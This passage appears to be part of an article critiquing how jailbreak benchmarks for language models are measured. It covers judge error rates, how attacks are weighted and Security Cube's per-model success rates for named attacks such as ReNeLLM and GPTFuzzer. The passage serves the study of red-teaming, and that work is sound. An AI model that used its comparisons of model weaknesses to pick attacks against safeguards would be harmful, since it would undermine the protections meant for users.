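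The benchmark uses the same requests, attacks, judge and grade boundaries for every model, which removes most of the differences that make published comparisons unreliable. But a model with a smaller gap between its scores on plain requests and under attack is not necessarily safer, because a model that already fails on plain requests has fewer safe replies to lose. For example, among the request categories, sexual content had the smallest gap, 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of safe replies under attack, 52.9%. A comparison between models therefore needs both scores as well as the gap, all of which Goel and colleagues report.

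The judge is a bigger problem. When Goel and colleagues tested it on 921 labeled items combined with the attacks, it missed 17.1% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. At the same error rates on plain requests, it would have flagged at least 29.7% of the replies even if every model had been perfectly safe, but it flagged only 20.1%. It must therefore wrongly flag safe replies less often on plain requests than under attack, so some of the resilience gap probably comes from a change in the judge's error rate rather than in the models' behavior.

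The correction formula suggests this effect could be large. The judge flagged 39.9% of replies under attack. With the published error rates, the true share of unsafe replies would be (0.399 − 0.297) ÷ (0.829 − 0.297), or about 19%, roughly the share the judge flagged for plain requests. The true gap between attacks and plain requests is unlikely to be zero, since the judge surely makes mistakes on plain requests too, and its error rates on the labeled items may not hold for the full test. But the published figures don't establish how large the gap is or how it differs between two models. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't accurate enough for a final version and describe the current one as a test of the method.

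The results also depend on which attacks are in the collection. All but one of the attacks made at least one model safer than it was on plain requests, and all but one reduced at least one model's share of safe replies by more than 30 percentage points. The score gives every attack equal weight, so adding several weak attacks would make all models look more robust. Goel and colleagues want the collection to represent the attacks that models face in use. MLCommons (2026) took a step toward this in February with version 0.7, which starts from a taxonomy of attacks. A taxonomy can show which kinds of attack a test covers, but setting the weights would still require data on how often attackers use each kind.

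The benchmark covers only single-message attacks, so its results may not carry over to longer conversations. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared success rates for single-message and multi-turn attacks on the same models. The difference ranged from 35 percentage points in one direction for Nova Lite to 55 points in the other for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Many measures in one table

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, instead report many measures together, using a framework called Security Cube. Seven of the measures are for attacks, and they include success rate, stability, cost and how well an attack transfers to other models. Others are for defenses and judges. The researchers applied 13 attacks to ten models from 2023–2025, using requests from HarmBench.

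These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the models. ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer are two of the attacks.

| Model | Average of 13 attacks | ReNeLLM | GPTFuzzer | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8 | 68.5 | 9.0 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2 | 79.5 | 1.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6 | 27.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 73.0 |

Claude and Gemini have almost the same average attack success rate but very different weaknesses. Without ReNeLLM, the averages would be 18.5% for Claude and 23.3% for Gemini. Without GPTFuzzer, they would be 25.0% and 20.2%. So which model looks safer depends on whether the test includes one particular attack. An attacker who can choose would use whichever attack works best on each model, and by that standard Gemini is the safest of the four and Claude the least safe.

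The additional measures are useful, but some are easy to misread. Stability is the standard deviation of the results when researchers repeat an attack on the same request, so a lower value means more stable results. Like the stability score across system prompts, it doesn't show whether the attack usually succeeds or fails. A value of 0.4 could mean two successes in ten or eight in ten. The transfer ratio divides an attack's success rate on a new model by its rate on the model it was made for, so it can be high even when the attack rarely succeeds on the new model. The attack with the highest average ratio, 2.62, succeeded on only 11.4% of requests to the new models.

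Another measure shows how concentrated an attack's successes are on a few models. It divides the attack's success rate on each model by the sum of its rates on all models, then squares these shares and adds them. With ten models, the lowest possible value is 0.1. An attack gets this value if it succeeds equally often on every model, whether on 1% of requests or 100%. None of these three measures can be interpreted without the success rate.

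Security Cube also compares judges with people, and its results look much better than those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. JailJudge, which did little better than chance in that paper, came within 8 percentage points of the success rate that people found. The two studies used different replies, and Security Cube's measure is also more lenient because it compares only totals. If a judge missed 20 real successes and counted 20 failures as successes, the measured rate would still be right. On another model, the same judge might make mistakes mostly in one direction, which would make the measured rate too high or too low.

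The table holds the requests and the named attacks fixed, but not the effort. On Llama-3-8B, the attacks used between about 900 and 444,000 tokens per request, so their success rates don't show which attack would work better with the same number of tokens. Comparing models under the same attack is more reliable, provided the attacker has the same access to each model.

That condition may not hold for the most expensive attack, which Xu and colleagues describe as using the model's internals. It succeeded on at least 91% of requests to all five open models, but on 5% or fewer for four of the five closed ones. They attribute the low rates to recent advances in safety training, but the attack still succeeded on 95% of requests to Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025. The closed models may have better training or extra filters, or the attack may work less well when the attacker can't see inside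 the model. To separate these explanations, testers could rerun the attack on the open models with only the access that the closed models allow.
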